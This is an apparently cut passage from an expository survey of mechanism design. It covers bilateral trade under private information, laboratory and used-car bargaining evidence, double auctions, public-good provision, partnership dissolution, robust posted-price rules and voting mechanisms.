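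Suppose a seller has value *c*, and let *m* be the median of the buyer's possible values above *c*. Buyers with values above *m* account for at least half of the expected gains from trade with this seller. The gain from trading with such a buyer, whose value is *v*₂, is the sum of *m* − *c* and *v*₂ − *m*. The seller can secure the first part by asking for *m*. To bound the second part, Deng and colleagues divide the buyer's values above *m* into slices, each containing half of the remaining probability, and compare each slice with what a buyer could get by naming the price. The first-best gain is therefore at most twice the gain when the seller names the price plus eight times the gain when the buyer does. They then improved the guarantee from 1/10 to 1/8.23 of the first-best gain by replacing the median with a different cut-off.

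Later work quickly raised the figure. Liu and colleagues report that tossing a coin to decide who names the price is now known to achieve at least 1/e, or 37 per cent, and that in some cases it achieves no more than 44 per cent. They themselves show that the second-best rule always achieves at least half. This guarantee cannot be improved, because they also found distributions for which no rule achieves noticeably more than half.

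Such distributions are rather unusual. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026) shows that at least about 72.5 per cent of the possible gains can be achieved when the buyer's values have a monotone hazard rate, which means that the correction (1 − *F*₂)/*f*₂ never grows as the value rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all have this property. Private information alone can therefore destroy up to half of the possible gains, but the unavoidable loss is at most about 27.5 per cent for these familiar distributions.

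### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign each participant a value, which tells them exactly which trades were worthwhile. In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) reported eight experiments with the split-the-difference game. The participants captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids broadly resembled the linear equilibrium rather than any of the others.

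*An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information* (Sopher and Sopher, 2012) reports results for the uniform case. Eighteen people played 49 rounds with values between 0 and 100, changing partners and roles at random. They captured 73 per cent of the available gains, compared with the theoretical maximum of 84 per cent and the 75 per cent they could have expected from a fixed price of 50. Of the 27 per cent they lost, 16 points were unavoidable under the theorem and the other 11 were due to how they played.

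Their bids also responded more strongly to their values than the equilibrium predicts. For each extra unit of value, buyers raised their bids by 0.87 and sellers raised their asking prices by 0.91, instead of the predicted 0.67. A buyer who valued the good at 90 bid about 77 on average, while the theory predicts 68. The buyers and sellers with the most to gain from bluffing therefore bluffed less than predicted.

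People's bids can resemble the equilibrium even if they do not reason their way to it. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, point out that a mixture of simpler habits produces the same average bids. Suppose a quarter of buyers think that the seller's price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Their best bid is (2/3)*v*₂. The other three-quarters expect sellers to reason in this simple way, and bid (2/3)*v*₂ + 1/9. The average is (2/3)*v*₂ + 1/12, which is the equilibrium bid.

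To tell the explanations apart, they tested a case in which the theorem does not apply. The object was worth 10 or 70 to the seller and 30 or 90 to the buyer, each with probability 1/2. The game then has a fully efficient equilibrium, in which a seller with value 10 and a buyer with value 30 both name 30, and a seller with value 70 and a buyer with value 90 both name 70. Participants did not reach full efficiency, and the whole shortfall came from how they played, since private information did not force any loss here.

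The efficient equilibrium is also fragile. A buyer who values the good at 30 gains nothing by paying 30, so if even a few sellers honestly ask for 10, she does better by bidding less than 30 and trading only with them. Possajennikov and Saran added computerised traders that always named their true value, but efficiency did not fall, probably because the human players had never settled on the efficient equilibrium.

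Some people seem to bluff out of habit. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, participants kept shading their bids even when the rules made honesty strictly the best strategy.

### What talking changes

Talking before bidding should not raise the traders' gains above 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade in the uniform case, because that limit applies to the equilibria of every voluntary bargaining game. But Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that people who talked first did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. The pairs agreed in conversation on a single price that reflected both their values, and then both named it.

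In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman likewise compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication. According to Possajennikov and Saran, successful pairs in these experiments either told each other their true values or agreed on one price. Neither habit would last if everyone pursued only their own payoff, because a buyer who expects the seller to believe her gains by understating her value. The results therefore do not contradict the theorem. They suggest that many people dislike lying to someone's face, or expect to be caught.

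When Possajennikov and Saran let their participants meet face to face, trade became more efficient, but not fully efficient, because some people misstated their values and the talks then sometimes reached an impasse. The timing of the talks may also matter. In Sopher and Sopher's experiment, pairs who chatted by computer before learning their values captured 81 per cent of the gains, while pairs who chatted afterwards captured only 70 per cent, slightly less than those who could not chat at all. This may be because people find it easier to agree to be honest before they know how much they would lose by it. But the experiment had only one session of each version, so the differences could be due to the particular groups.

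They also offered traders a formal agreement to report their values and split the gain equally. With this option, pairs captured 87 per cent if they chose whether to join before learning their values and 82 per cent if they chose afterwards, although only a little over half joined. The 87 per cent is above the theoretical maximum because the experimenters revealed both true values after the trade, a check that ordinary traders rarely have, so a liar could not profit.

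### Bargaining over used cars

Outside the laboratory, nobody observes the traders' values. When a negotiation fails, the buyer may have valued the object less than the seller did, in which case they didn't miss a worthwhile trade. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) reports that a typical bargaining session on eBay's German site led to a sale only 44 per cent of the time, but we cannot tell from this alone how many worthwhile trades people missed.

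Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, found a way to estimate the missing values, using data on about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale market, where dealers buy cars from other dealers, banks and rental companies. Each car first goes through an auction in which the seller sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is below that minimum, the highest bidder and the seller negotiate by exchanging offers.

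Larsen estimated the distribution of buyers' values from the auction bids, and put upper and lower bounds on the distribution of sellers' values using their first responses to the highest bid. A seller who accepts must value the car at no more than the bid, and one who walks away must value it at no less. Larsen then estimated which types reached a deal and compared the result with the first-best and the second-best. This method does not require knowing which equilibrium people were playing. The table gives the estimates for cars sold by dealers, shown as ranges because the sellers' values are known only within bounds.

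| | Dollars per negotiation |
|---|---|
| First-best gain | 2,442 to 5,045 |
| Second-best gain | 2,397 to 5,029 |
| Actual gain | 1,993 to 3,933 |
| Loss that private information makes unavoidable | 9 to 59 |
| Further loss in actual bargaining | 377 to 1,123 |

Dealers and their buyers lost 17 to 23 per cent of the first-best gains. For cars sold by large institutions, the loss was 12 to 20 per cent. Negotiations over dealers' cars failed about 35 per cent of the time, and in roughly half to two-thirds of these failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Only part of the lost gains was unavoidable, and the rest was at least six times as large.

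The unavoidable loss is so small partly because buyers' and sellers' values overlap little. The buyer valued the car more in 82 to 87 per cent of negotiations. But the shape of the distributions must matter too. If the seller's value were uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 0.5 and 1.5, trade would be worthwhile 88 per cent of the time, yet the second-best rule would still lose about 9 per cent of the gains. In Larsen's data it loses at most about 2.4 per cent, so the uniform example used in most of the theory is a poor guide to this market.

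Larsen suggests several reasons for the further loss. Traders may be playing one of the worse equilibria, or the exchange of offers may be inefficient however they play it. The second-best rule may also be too demanding a benchmark, because it assumes that everyone knows the distribution of values and understands why honesty is in their interest. This last explanation is less convincing here than elsewhere, because a rule that is easy to explain comes close to the second-best. If the seller simply made one final offer, the expected gain would be 2,344 to 4,999 dollars. However, sellers would have to refuse to haggle after a rejection. Buyers' expected gain would also fall from over 800 dollars to between 474 and 649, and the auction house needs buyers to keep coming.

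Loss beyond the theorem's minimum may also be due to private information. Larsen points out that the other obstacles might also disappear if both sides knew everything. The theorem gives only the loss that is unavoidable under the best possible rule, and people who are unsure of each other's values can lose more by choosing a bad rule or misjudging how hard to bargain.

The auction before the negotiation also helps, because it selects a buyer who is likely to value the car highly. Larsen estimated that if sellers bargained with a random bidder instead, the two sides would lose 39 to 45 per cent of the possible gains. Almost all of this loss would again be avoidable in theory.

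Evidence from another part of the used-car trade supports the view that many failed deals could have succeeded. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied tens of thousands of negotiations between businesses, each mediated over the phone by an employee of a third-party company. The most effective mediators were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than the least effective, and they did this by helping the two sides agree sooner, not by pressing people who disagreed to keep talking.

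## Does the loss shrink or grow with more people, more owners or more goods?

Larsen's used-car sellers did better when an auction had first selected a keen buyer, which suggests that more traders help. In a market for ordinary goods, the loss shrinks quickly as the number of traders grows. But when a group must pay for a shared project and anyone can refuse, adding people can make the loss almost total.

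### Many buyers and sellers

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices at the same time, and a fixed rule uses them to set a single price. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, analysed a market with *m* sellers who each have one item and *m* buyers who each want one. The auctioneer ranks all 2*m* offers from lowest to highest, and the offer in place *m* + 1 becomes the price. Sellers who asked for less than the price sell, and buyers who bid at least the price buy. If the sellers ask for 0.2 and 0.6 and the buyers bid 0.5 and 0.9, the third-lowest offer is 0.6, so the seller at 0.2 sells to the buyer at 0.9 for 0.6.

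A seller's own offer never sets the price at which he sells, so honesty is best for him whatever the others do. A buyer's bid can set the price she pays, so she bids less than her value. If she raises her bid *b* slightly, she may overtake a rival offer and get an item she would have missed, which gains her about *v* − *b*. But she may only push up the price of an item she would have bought anyway. As the market grows, more rival offers lie close to hers, so overtaking one becomes more likely relative to setting the price. If all values have the same distribution *F*, with density *f*, and she expects the others to be honest, the two effects balance when

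*v* − *b* = *F*(*b*)/(*m* × *f*(*b*)).

For uniform values between 0 and 1, this gives *b* = *v* × *m*/(*m* + 1), which is also an equilibrium when every buyer bids this way. A buyer at 0.9 bids 0.45 against a single seller, 0.60 with two traders on each side and 0.83 with twelve. Satterthwaite and Williams proved that, for other distributions too, the gap between value and bid shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m* in every equilibrium where sellers are honest and buyers share a strategy. (As in the two-person game, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody trades.)

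The share of the gains that traders lose falls faster, in proportion to 1/*m*². If buyers understate their values by about 1/*m*, the auction misses only trades that would have gained about 1/*m* each. However large the market, only a handful of traders have values that close to the price, so the auction misses few trades. The total loss is therefore about 1/*m*, while the total gains grow with *m*. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, proved both rates for double auctions in which buyers and sellers misreport.

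Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, calculated how much traders would lose under the second-best rule. The table compares this loss with the losses under the double auction and under a fixed price of 1/2, again for uniform values.

| Traders on each side | Loss, second-best rule | Loss, double auction | Loss, fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
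| 1 | 15.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12.6% |

With six traders on each side, the double auction already secures more than 99 per cent of the possible gains. The fixed price does much worse because there are usually more willing traders on one side than on the other. Traders on the larger side are then chosen at random, which may leave out the buyer with the most to gain. Rustichini (1992), in an earlier version of the same paper, put the fixed price's loss at the order of 1/√*m*.

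Unlike the second-best rule, the double auction has the same rules whatever the distributions of values, and traders lose little by using it. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams (2002) judged mechanisms by the least favourable distributions for each market size. By this standard, no mechanism that is incentive compatible, voluntary and balances its budget on average reduces the loss faster than the double auction as the market grows.

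These results assume independent private values. *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018) extends the analysis to values that are correlated or depend on what other traders know. Earlier convergence results for those cases, by Cripps and Swinkels and by Reny and Perry, were for large numbers of traders. *Randomized Double Auctions* (Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts, 2020) reports that double auctions in the laboratory reliably approach the competitive outcome when supply and demand are stable or follow a regular cycle.

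### Many people and one project

Suppose *n* neighbours are considering a playground that costs 0.1 per neighbour, because a larger neighbourhood needs a larger playground. Each neighbour's value for it is uniform between 0 and 1. The average value is five times the cost per neighbour, so with ten or more neighbours they should almost always build. But they must raise the money themselves, and any of them can block the playground by refusing to take part.

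Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that in problems of this kind, with independent types and under mild conditions, the probability that the project goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile. Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig had reached a similar conclusion about public goods in 1986, and Rafael Rob had done so in 1989 for a polluting plant whose owner must compensate the residents but cannot observe how much each of them suffers.

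The envelope formula explains why. Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that the neighbours build if one of them reports *v*. Her expected payment is the value she gets minus the gain she must keep,

*v* × *p*(*v*) − ∫ *p*(*t*) d*t* − *U*(0), with *t* running from 0 to *v*.

In a very large group, one neighbour's report hardly changes the decision, so *p* is nearly the same for every report. The first two terms then cancel, leaving −*U*(0), which can't be positive because a neighbour who values the playground at 0 must not expect a loss. A neighbour who values it at 0.9 therefore pays nothing either, since she could claim to value it at 0 and almost certainly get the same decision.

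In a group of moderate size, each neighbour has some influence and will pay something for it. Her virtual value is 2*v* − 1, and the neighbours can cover the cost only if this averages at least 0.1 per person when they build, which means their values must average at least 0.55. The average is often that high by chance with ten neighbours, but with 400 it is nearly always very close to 0.5.

In expectation, *n* neighbours can raise at most about 0.23√*n*, which is 2.3 for a hundred neighbours and 23 for ten thousand, while the cost of the playground rises from 10 to 1,000. If the cost stayed at 10 regardless of group size, a large enough group could pay for it. The table gives the approximate probability of building under the second-best rule when the cost grows with the group and when it stays fixed.

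| Neighbours | Cost of 0.1 per neighbour | Fixed total cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 46% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 99% |

Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, proved a general version of the second case. When benefits and costs do not depend on the number of participants, the second-best amount of a public good approaches the first-best amount as the group grows, provided that the first-best amount stays bounded. If the first-best amount keeps growing, the second-best amount may not approach it. With benefit and cost functions of constant elasticity, the second-best amount also grows, but it is a shrinking fraction of the first-best amount.

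So the pessimistic result depends on how costs grow with the number of people. A radio broadcast costs about the same for a thousand listeners as for a million, so it is closer to Hellwig's case. Compensation for pollution is closer to the pessimistic one, because each additional resident is another person to compensate.

Having little influence helps in a large market because a buyer who understates her value hardly moves the price but may lose the item. It hurts here because a neighbour who understates her value can still use the playground. Excluding people who do not pay discourages understatement, since a neighbour who understates her value may then lose access. In a large neighbourhood with a cost of 0.1 per person, an entrance fee of about 0.113 would pay for the playground. It would keep out about 11 per cent of the neighbours, but they value the playground so little that less than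 2 per cent of the possible gains would be lost.

If nobody can be excluded and one person's refusal does not stop the project, a person who refuses to contribute may still enjoy whatever the others provide. Konishi and Shinohara (2010) found that with this kind of free-riding, for many ways of sharing the cost, the amount provided falls to zero as more copies of the same population join the economy.

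The difficulty disappears if people can be compelled to take part, because the expected-externality mechanism then works in a group of any size. In practice, large communities usually fund public goods through taxes and often vote on which ones to provide.

### Partners who might buy or sell

The two-person theorem assumes that one person owns the whole object. Business partners, divorcing couples and heirs often own an object jointly, and efficiency then requires whoever values it most to buy out the others. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) found in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that this is often possible without a subsidy.

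Suppose two partners own shares *r* and 1 − *r* of a business, and each one's value for the whole business is uniform between 0 and 1. If the partner with the higher value always gets it, a partner at *v* gets it with probability *v*. By the envelope formula, the first partner's expected utility is *K* + *v*²/2, where *K* is what she would expect at a value of 0. Keeping her share would be worth *rv*, so her gain from taking part is

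*K* + *v*²/2 − *rv*.

This is smallest at *v* = *r*, where it equals *K* − *r*²/2. So she is willing to take part at every value only if *K* is at least *r*²/2, and the other partner similarly needs at least (1 − *r*)²/2.

The higher of the two values averages 2/3. The *v*²/2 terms average 1/6 for each partner, which leaves 1/3 to cover both partners' minimum requirements. The partnership can therefore dissolve efficiently if

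*r*²/2 + (1 − *r*)²/2 ≤ 1/3,

which holds when each share is between about 0.21 and 0.79. With equal shares the partners need only 1/4. If one of them owns everything, they need 1/2 and are short by 1/6, the same subsidy that a buyer and a seller need.

The owner of a whole object can only sell, so he always wants to exaggerate its value. A partner with half the business does not know whether she will buy or sell. If she exaggerates, she may get more for her share, but she may also end up buying the other half for more than it is worth to her. At *v* = *r*, her chance of getting the business equals the share she already owns, so on average she neither buys nor sells. She then has no reason to overstate or understate her value and needs no reward for honesty.

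Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that dissolves a partnership efficiently whenever any mechanism can. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the business and pays the other the difference between their bids. In the uniform case, a partner with value *v* bids *v*²/2. If the partners' values are 0.8 and 0.4, they bid 0.32 and 0.08, and the higher bidder pays 0.24 for a half share worth 0.4 to her and 0.2 to the other. When shares are unequal, the partner with the smaller share first makes a fixed payment to the partner with the larger one. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, this payment is 0.1.

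Both partners expect to gain from this game, but one may lose badly. If their values are 0.90 and 0.85, the second partner gives up a half share worth 0.425 to him and receives only 0.044. He might well refuse to pay or hand over his share at that point, so both must sign an enforceable agreement before they see the bids.

Cramton and colleagues proved that, whatever distribution of values the partners share, partners with equal shares can dissolve the partnership efficiently, while a sole owner can never sell efficiently, even to many potential buyers. When values are uniformly distributed, efficient dissolution is possible for 58 per cent of the possible divisions of ownership between two partners, 93 per cent among four and 99 per cent among six.

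The idea came from a Federal Communications Commission plan to allocate cellular telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of *n* applicants has a 1/*n* chance of winning, which is like owning an equal share. The applicants would do better to form a cartel and play the bidding game than to hold the lottery and let the winner resell, because the draw creates a sole owner.

Shared ownership is less reliable when one partner knows something that affects what the firm is worth to the others, such as the state of its accounts. Moldovanu surveys such cases in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* and finds that differences in information become a major obstacle, whereas with private values the main obstacle is unequal shares.

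### Two assets at once

Negotiations often cover several assets, such as the patents in a merger. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) consider two people and two different assets. Each person privately knows how much they value each asset alone and both together. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separate values added together, and substitutes if it is worth less. The table shows when efficient, voluntary trade is possible without a subsidy. "Sometimes" means for some distributions of values, and "never" means for none.

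| Initial ownership | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns both | Never | Sometimes |
| Each person owns one | Sometimes | Never |

If one person owns both complements, efficiency requires keeping the pair together, so the two people are in effect a buyer and a seller of a single object. Separate owners of complements have more to gain from trade. Suppose two neighbours each own a plot that is worth at most 1 to either of them on its own, while their values for the pair are drawn independently and uniformly between 3 and 5. If the neighbour with the higher value always gets the pair, it is worth 4.33 on average. For both to report their values honestly, each must receive on average 0.33 more than their lowest type would. That leaves 3.67 for the two lowest types together, which is more than the 2 at most that they would give up by taking part.

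Separate owners of different assets that are substitutes can't trade efficiently, even though each could buy as well as sell. Partners in a business have less reason to misstate its value, because the same claim affects them both as buyers and as sellers. With two different assets, an owner can claim to value her own highly and the other owner's at nothing. She can't do this when the assets are identical, and Figueroa and Skreta find that efficient trade is then sometimes possible again.

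The table's entry for a sole owner of two substitutes holds only if owning both assets can make a person worse off than owning just one, as might happen with patents that require maintenance fees. The owner then gives up little by agreeing to trade. Efficient trade would no longer be possible if he could discard an unwanted asset at no cost. It is also impossible if the two assets are identical and the traders do not know in advance who values them more.

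## Which rules still work when nobody knows the odds?

Running the second-best trading rule or the expected-externality mechanism requires knowing how likely each type is. The economist Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that this assumes too much. Traders may all know the rules of an auction, but they seldom know what probabilities the others have in mind, and neither does the designer. Wilson expected the theory to help with practical problems only as economists learned to do without such assumptions.

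Mistaken beliefs can lead a trader to lie. Under the expected-externality plan for Myerson's buyer and seller, a weak trader does so if he is too confident that the other is also weak.

### Bets on other people's reports

The assumption looks even less realistic when types are correlated, because a designer who knows the odds can then achieve almost anything. In Myerson's example, the object is worth 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and 20 or 100 dollars to the buyer. The seller is weak at 0 and strong at 80, while the buyer is weak at 100 and strong at 20. Suppose that each has a 60 per cent chance of facing someone of the same kind. Two weak traders trade at 50 dollars. If only one is weak, they trade at the price where the strong one breaks even. A weak trader then expects to gain 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 dollars by being honest, and 0.6 × 80 = 48 dollars by claiming to be strong.

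A broker can remove the temptation to lie with a bet. A trader who claims to be strong receives 20 dollars from the broker if the other trader also claims to be strong, and otherwise pays the broker 30 dollars. A strong trader expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0 from the bet. A weak trader who lies expects 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10, which cancels what he would gain by lying. The two traders then make every worthwhile trade, neither expects a loss, and the broker breaks even on average. With stakes of 96 and 144 dollars, the broker could also charge weak traders a fee of 38 dollars and keep the entire gain from trade.

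In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out exactly when a seller can earn as much as if he knew what each bidder would pay. In lecture slides, McAfee and Reny (2025) describe the construction as a menu of fee schedules, one for each possible value, with fees that depend on what the other bidder reports. Each schedule includes a bet that breaks even on average for a bidder with the matching value and loses money on average for anyone else. The seller raises the stakes until no bidder gains by choosing the wrong schedule. This works as long as a bidder's beliefs about the others at one value are never a mixture of the beliefs he would hold at other values.

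In *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, McAfee and Reny (1992) extended the idea to a continuous range of values. They also showed that a buyer and a seller can trade efficiently under certain conditions on the distribution, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on the assumption that values are independent.

Few economists regard these bets as practical, partly because the stakes can be so large. If the chance of facing someone of the same kind is 51 per cent instead of 60, the broker needs stakes of about 135 and 140 dollars, which is more than the object is ever worth. At 50.1 per cent, the stakes are about 1,260 dollars. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if bidders are risk averse or cannot be made to pay large losses.

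The bets also depend on exactly what people believe. With stakes of 135 and 140 dollars, a strong trader who thinks the chance is 50 per cent instead of 51 expects to lose almost 3 dollars, so he stays out. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2016) object in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* that a designer cannot know exactly what people believe. And if a weak trader and a strong one hold the same beliefs, the designer cannot use any bet to tell them apart.

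### Trade at a posted price

If honesty must instead be best whatever people believe about each other, it must be best for someone who is certain what the others will report. That person could be certain of any set of reports, so honesty must be best against all of them, which means the rule must be strategy-proof. Conversely, under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is also best on average whatever people believe.

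A mechanism can be made strategy-proof without lowering anyone's expected utility if an outsider keeps any money left over and covers any shortfall. Kushnir shows that for any incentive-compatible mechanism, some strategy-proof one gives every type the same expected utility and produces at least as much surplus. For example, the three neighbours could use Clarke's mechanism and each receive a fixed refund of 0.31, the average payment. Every type would then have the same expected utility as under the expected-externality mechanism. But the outsider would gain about 3.1 when the values are +5, −2 and −2, and would lose 0.9 when nobody has to pay.

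A buyer and a seller have far less choice of rules without an outsider. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed that if the budget balances and neither party ever regrets taking part, essentially the only strategy-proof trading rule is a posted price, where somebody fixes the price in advance and the two trade if both accept it.

To see why, suppose reports can affect the price. A seller who values the object at 0.2 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 trade at 0.5, while a seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.9 trade at 0.7. If the seller at 0.2 meets the buyer at 0.9, she could claim to be at 0.6 and pay 0.5, so she must pay no more than 0.5 when she reports honestly. But he could claim to be at 0.4 and receive 0.7, so he must receive at least 0.7 when he reports honestly. Both cannot be true, because he receives what she pays. The same argument applies to any two pairs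 who trade, so there can be only one price. If anyone ever trades at that price, everyone who would gain from doing so must be able to, or they would copy the report of someone who does.

A designer can also draw the price at random. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved that randomisation allows nothing beyond this, although a random price can be hard to recognise. In one of their examples, the traders report values between 0 and 1, trade with a probability equal to the difference between them, and split that difference equally. The price seems to respond to the reports, but the rule is strategy-proof because each trader gets the same expected payoff as from a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that such a price falls between their values equals the difference between them, and when it does, its average is their midpoint. If the values are also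 drawn uniformly, this rule secures half of the first-best gains, compared with three-quarters for a fixed price of 1/2.

Rules other than posted prices become possible when the conditions are relaxed. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, found a rule that yields larger expected gains than any posted price by letting the buyer pay more than the seller receives. *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* reports that other rules are also possible when the traders' values come from a discrete set.

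When there are several units to trade, the rule must also determine the quantity. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) studies trade in many units of many goods. If the rule involves no chance, the traders can exchange only certain multiples of a fixed bundle, at a fixed price per bundle. Each trader names the quantity they want, and they trade the smaller of the two.

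Strategy-proof rules can lose much of the gain from trade even when prices are fixed in advance. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2018) shows that with *M* units, no strategy-proof rule can guarantee more than 1/*M* of the gain from the best quantity that both traders prefer to no trade.

Suppose the traders can exchange up to two units at the fixed price. The buyer gains 1 from buying one unit and nothing from buying two, while the seller gains almost nothing from selling one and 1 from selling two. Either gain of 1 might really be a million, and then nearly all the possible gain would come from trading that person's favourite quantity. But the rule cannot reward a claim of a million, because everybody would make it. To guarantee a share α of the best gain, it must therefore choose one unit with a probability of at least α, and two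 units with a probability of nearly α or more. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so α is at most 1/2. A coin toss between the two quantities, with each trader free to refuse the result, achieves this share.

If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the best guarantee for *M* units is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*), which is 67 per cent for two units and 34 per cent for ten. These are worst cases, and a designer with some idea of the likely values could usually do better.

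Robust mechanisms lose much less efficiency in large markets. *Robust Mechanism Design of Exchange* (Andreyanov and Sadzik, 2021) presents trading mechanisms that use no probabilities, never need a subsidy, and are nearly efficient when there are many traders.

### When a vote beats payments

Clarke's mechanism is strategy-proof for public decisions, but the money it collects has to leave the group. In *Why Voting*, Drexl and Kleiner (2018) count this money as a loss and look for the rule that gives a group the largest expected total utility. They allow payments but require that the rule be strategy-proof, never need outside money, and not depend on people's names or on chance. They also require that nobody gain by abstaining and leaving the decision to the others.

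These conditions make refunds impossible. A neighbour's refund can depend only on the other two reports. Suppose that, under Clarke's rule, she is promised a refund whenever those reports are +5 and −2. If she reports +5 herself, the neighbours build, and they would still build if any one report were left out, so nobody pays and there is no money for the refund. Drexl and Kleiner prove that, whatever the others report, there is always some report she could make that leaves no money for a refund. The only rules that balance the budget are therefore votes with a fixed threshold, such as a simple or two-thirds majority.

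The group must choose between better decisions and smaller payments. Suppose each person's value is uniform between −3 and 3. By the envelope formula, if the group builds when a supporter's value is *v*, every supporter with a higher value keeps more. After subtracting payments, building at *v* is therefore worth

(1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*) = 3 − *v*

on average for each supporter at *v*. So a supporter at 1 counts for 2, and one at 2 counts for only 1. Likewise, an opponent at −*x* counts for 3 − *x*.

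A rule that responds to strong feelings has to charge people for expressing them, so the people who care most get the least weight. The group would therefore like to favour mild supporters over keen ones, but keen supporters would then pretend to be mild. The best the group can do is treat all supporters alike and all opponents alike, which requires only a vote and no payments.

With two such people, the first-best total is 1. Clarke's mechanism leaves 0.5 after payments, and a vote that requires both to agree gives 0.75. The expected-externality mechanism would achieve 1, but only if the designer knows the odds.

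This argument works when supporters' values have a monotone hazard rate, meaning that (1 − *F*)/*f* never rises with the value, and the matching ratio for opponents behaves the same way. The best threshold depends on the average strength of feeling on each side. If supporters gain 1 on average and opponents lose 3, a proposal should need three-quarters of the votes to pass.

Ruling out chance can lower the expected total a rule achieves. With four people, the best vote gives an expected total of 1.13, while drawing lots for one person to stand aside and collect the others' Clarke payments gives 1.22.

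### Penalties that nobody receives

The ratio (1 − *F*)/*f* rises when most people hardly care and a few care enormously. It is then worth measuring how strongly people care, even if doing so wastes time or effort. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, considers penalties such as waiting, lobbying or the trouble of turning up to vote. Cardinals electing a pope, for example, must stay in conclave until someone has two-thirds of the votes, so holding out means a longer wait.

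In one case of Kwiek's example, more than a third of voters care less than a tenth as much as the average voter, while 6 per cent care over four times as much. The ratio is then proportional to the square root of a voter's intensity, so the best rule adds up square roots. A lone supporter with intensity 9 counts for 3 and defeats two opponents with intensity 1, who together count for 2. She must bear a penalty of 4, the lowest intensity at which she would not have lost. The total is 9 − 4 = 5, compared with 2 if the majority wins. A supporter with intensity 3 would lose, although she cares more than both opponents combined, because the penalty would outweigh the gain from her winning.

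The kind of penalty also matters. Making people wait can be worthwhile even where charging them money would not be, if those who care most about the decision also mind waiting least. Kwiek also finds that making voting burdensome can improve on majority rule when voters differ enough in how strongly they care, because people who are nearly indifferent don't vote.

Honesty under Kwiek's best rule does not depend on anyone's beliefs, but a designer must know a good deal about the distribution to tell whether penalties will help.

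### Groups that can collude

Bierbrauer and Hellwig also arrive at voting, but by an argument that does not count lost money as a cost. They require public-good rules to withstand groups that coordinate their reports, whatever anyone believes.

In their example, ten people consider a project that costs 4 each, or 40 in total. Seven value it at 3 and three value it at 10, for a total of 51, so they should build it. Under Clarke's mechanism, everyone pays 4 and the seven each lose 1. If all seven report 0 instead, the reported total falls to 30, so the group doesn't build and nobody pays. As with the two playground opponents who exaggerated together, none of the seven gains by being the only one to switch back to the truth.

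Ruling out such agreements means that everyone must pay the same amount. Suppose the group does not build, and one person lowers her report to 0. The group still does not build, and strategy-proofness keeps her payment the same. If her new report reduced someone else's payment, the two could arrange it at no cost to her, and if it raised the payment, they could arrange the reverse. So nobody's payment can change. Now lower everyone's report to 0, one person at a time. Since the rule treats people alike, people with identical reports must pay the same amount, and because no payment changed along the way, they must have paid the same amount from the start. A similar argument covers the cases where the group builds.

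Everyone therefore faces the same fixed price for the project, much like a buyer and a seller at a posted price. Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that the decision can then depend only on how many people would gain at that price. If it also depended on how much they would gain, either the winners or the losers could benefit by misreporting together.

This can lead the group to the wrong decision. If three people value the project at 10, it is worthwhile only if at least four of the other seven value it at 3 instead of 0. But all seven vote against paying 4 each, so the votes are the same whether or not the project is worthwhile. The designer could charge everyone 1.1 even if the group does not build. Building would then cost each person only 2.9 more than not building, so people who value it at 3 would vote in favour, but the group would waste 11 every time it rejected the project.

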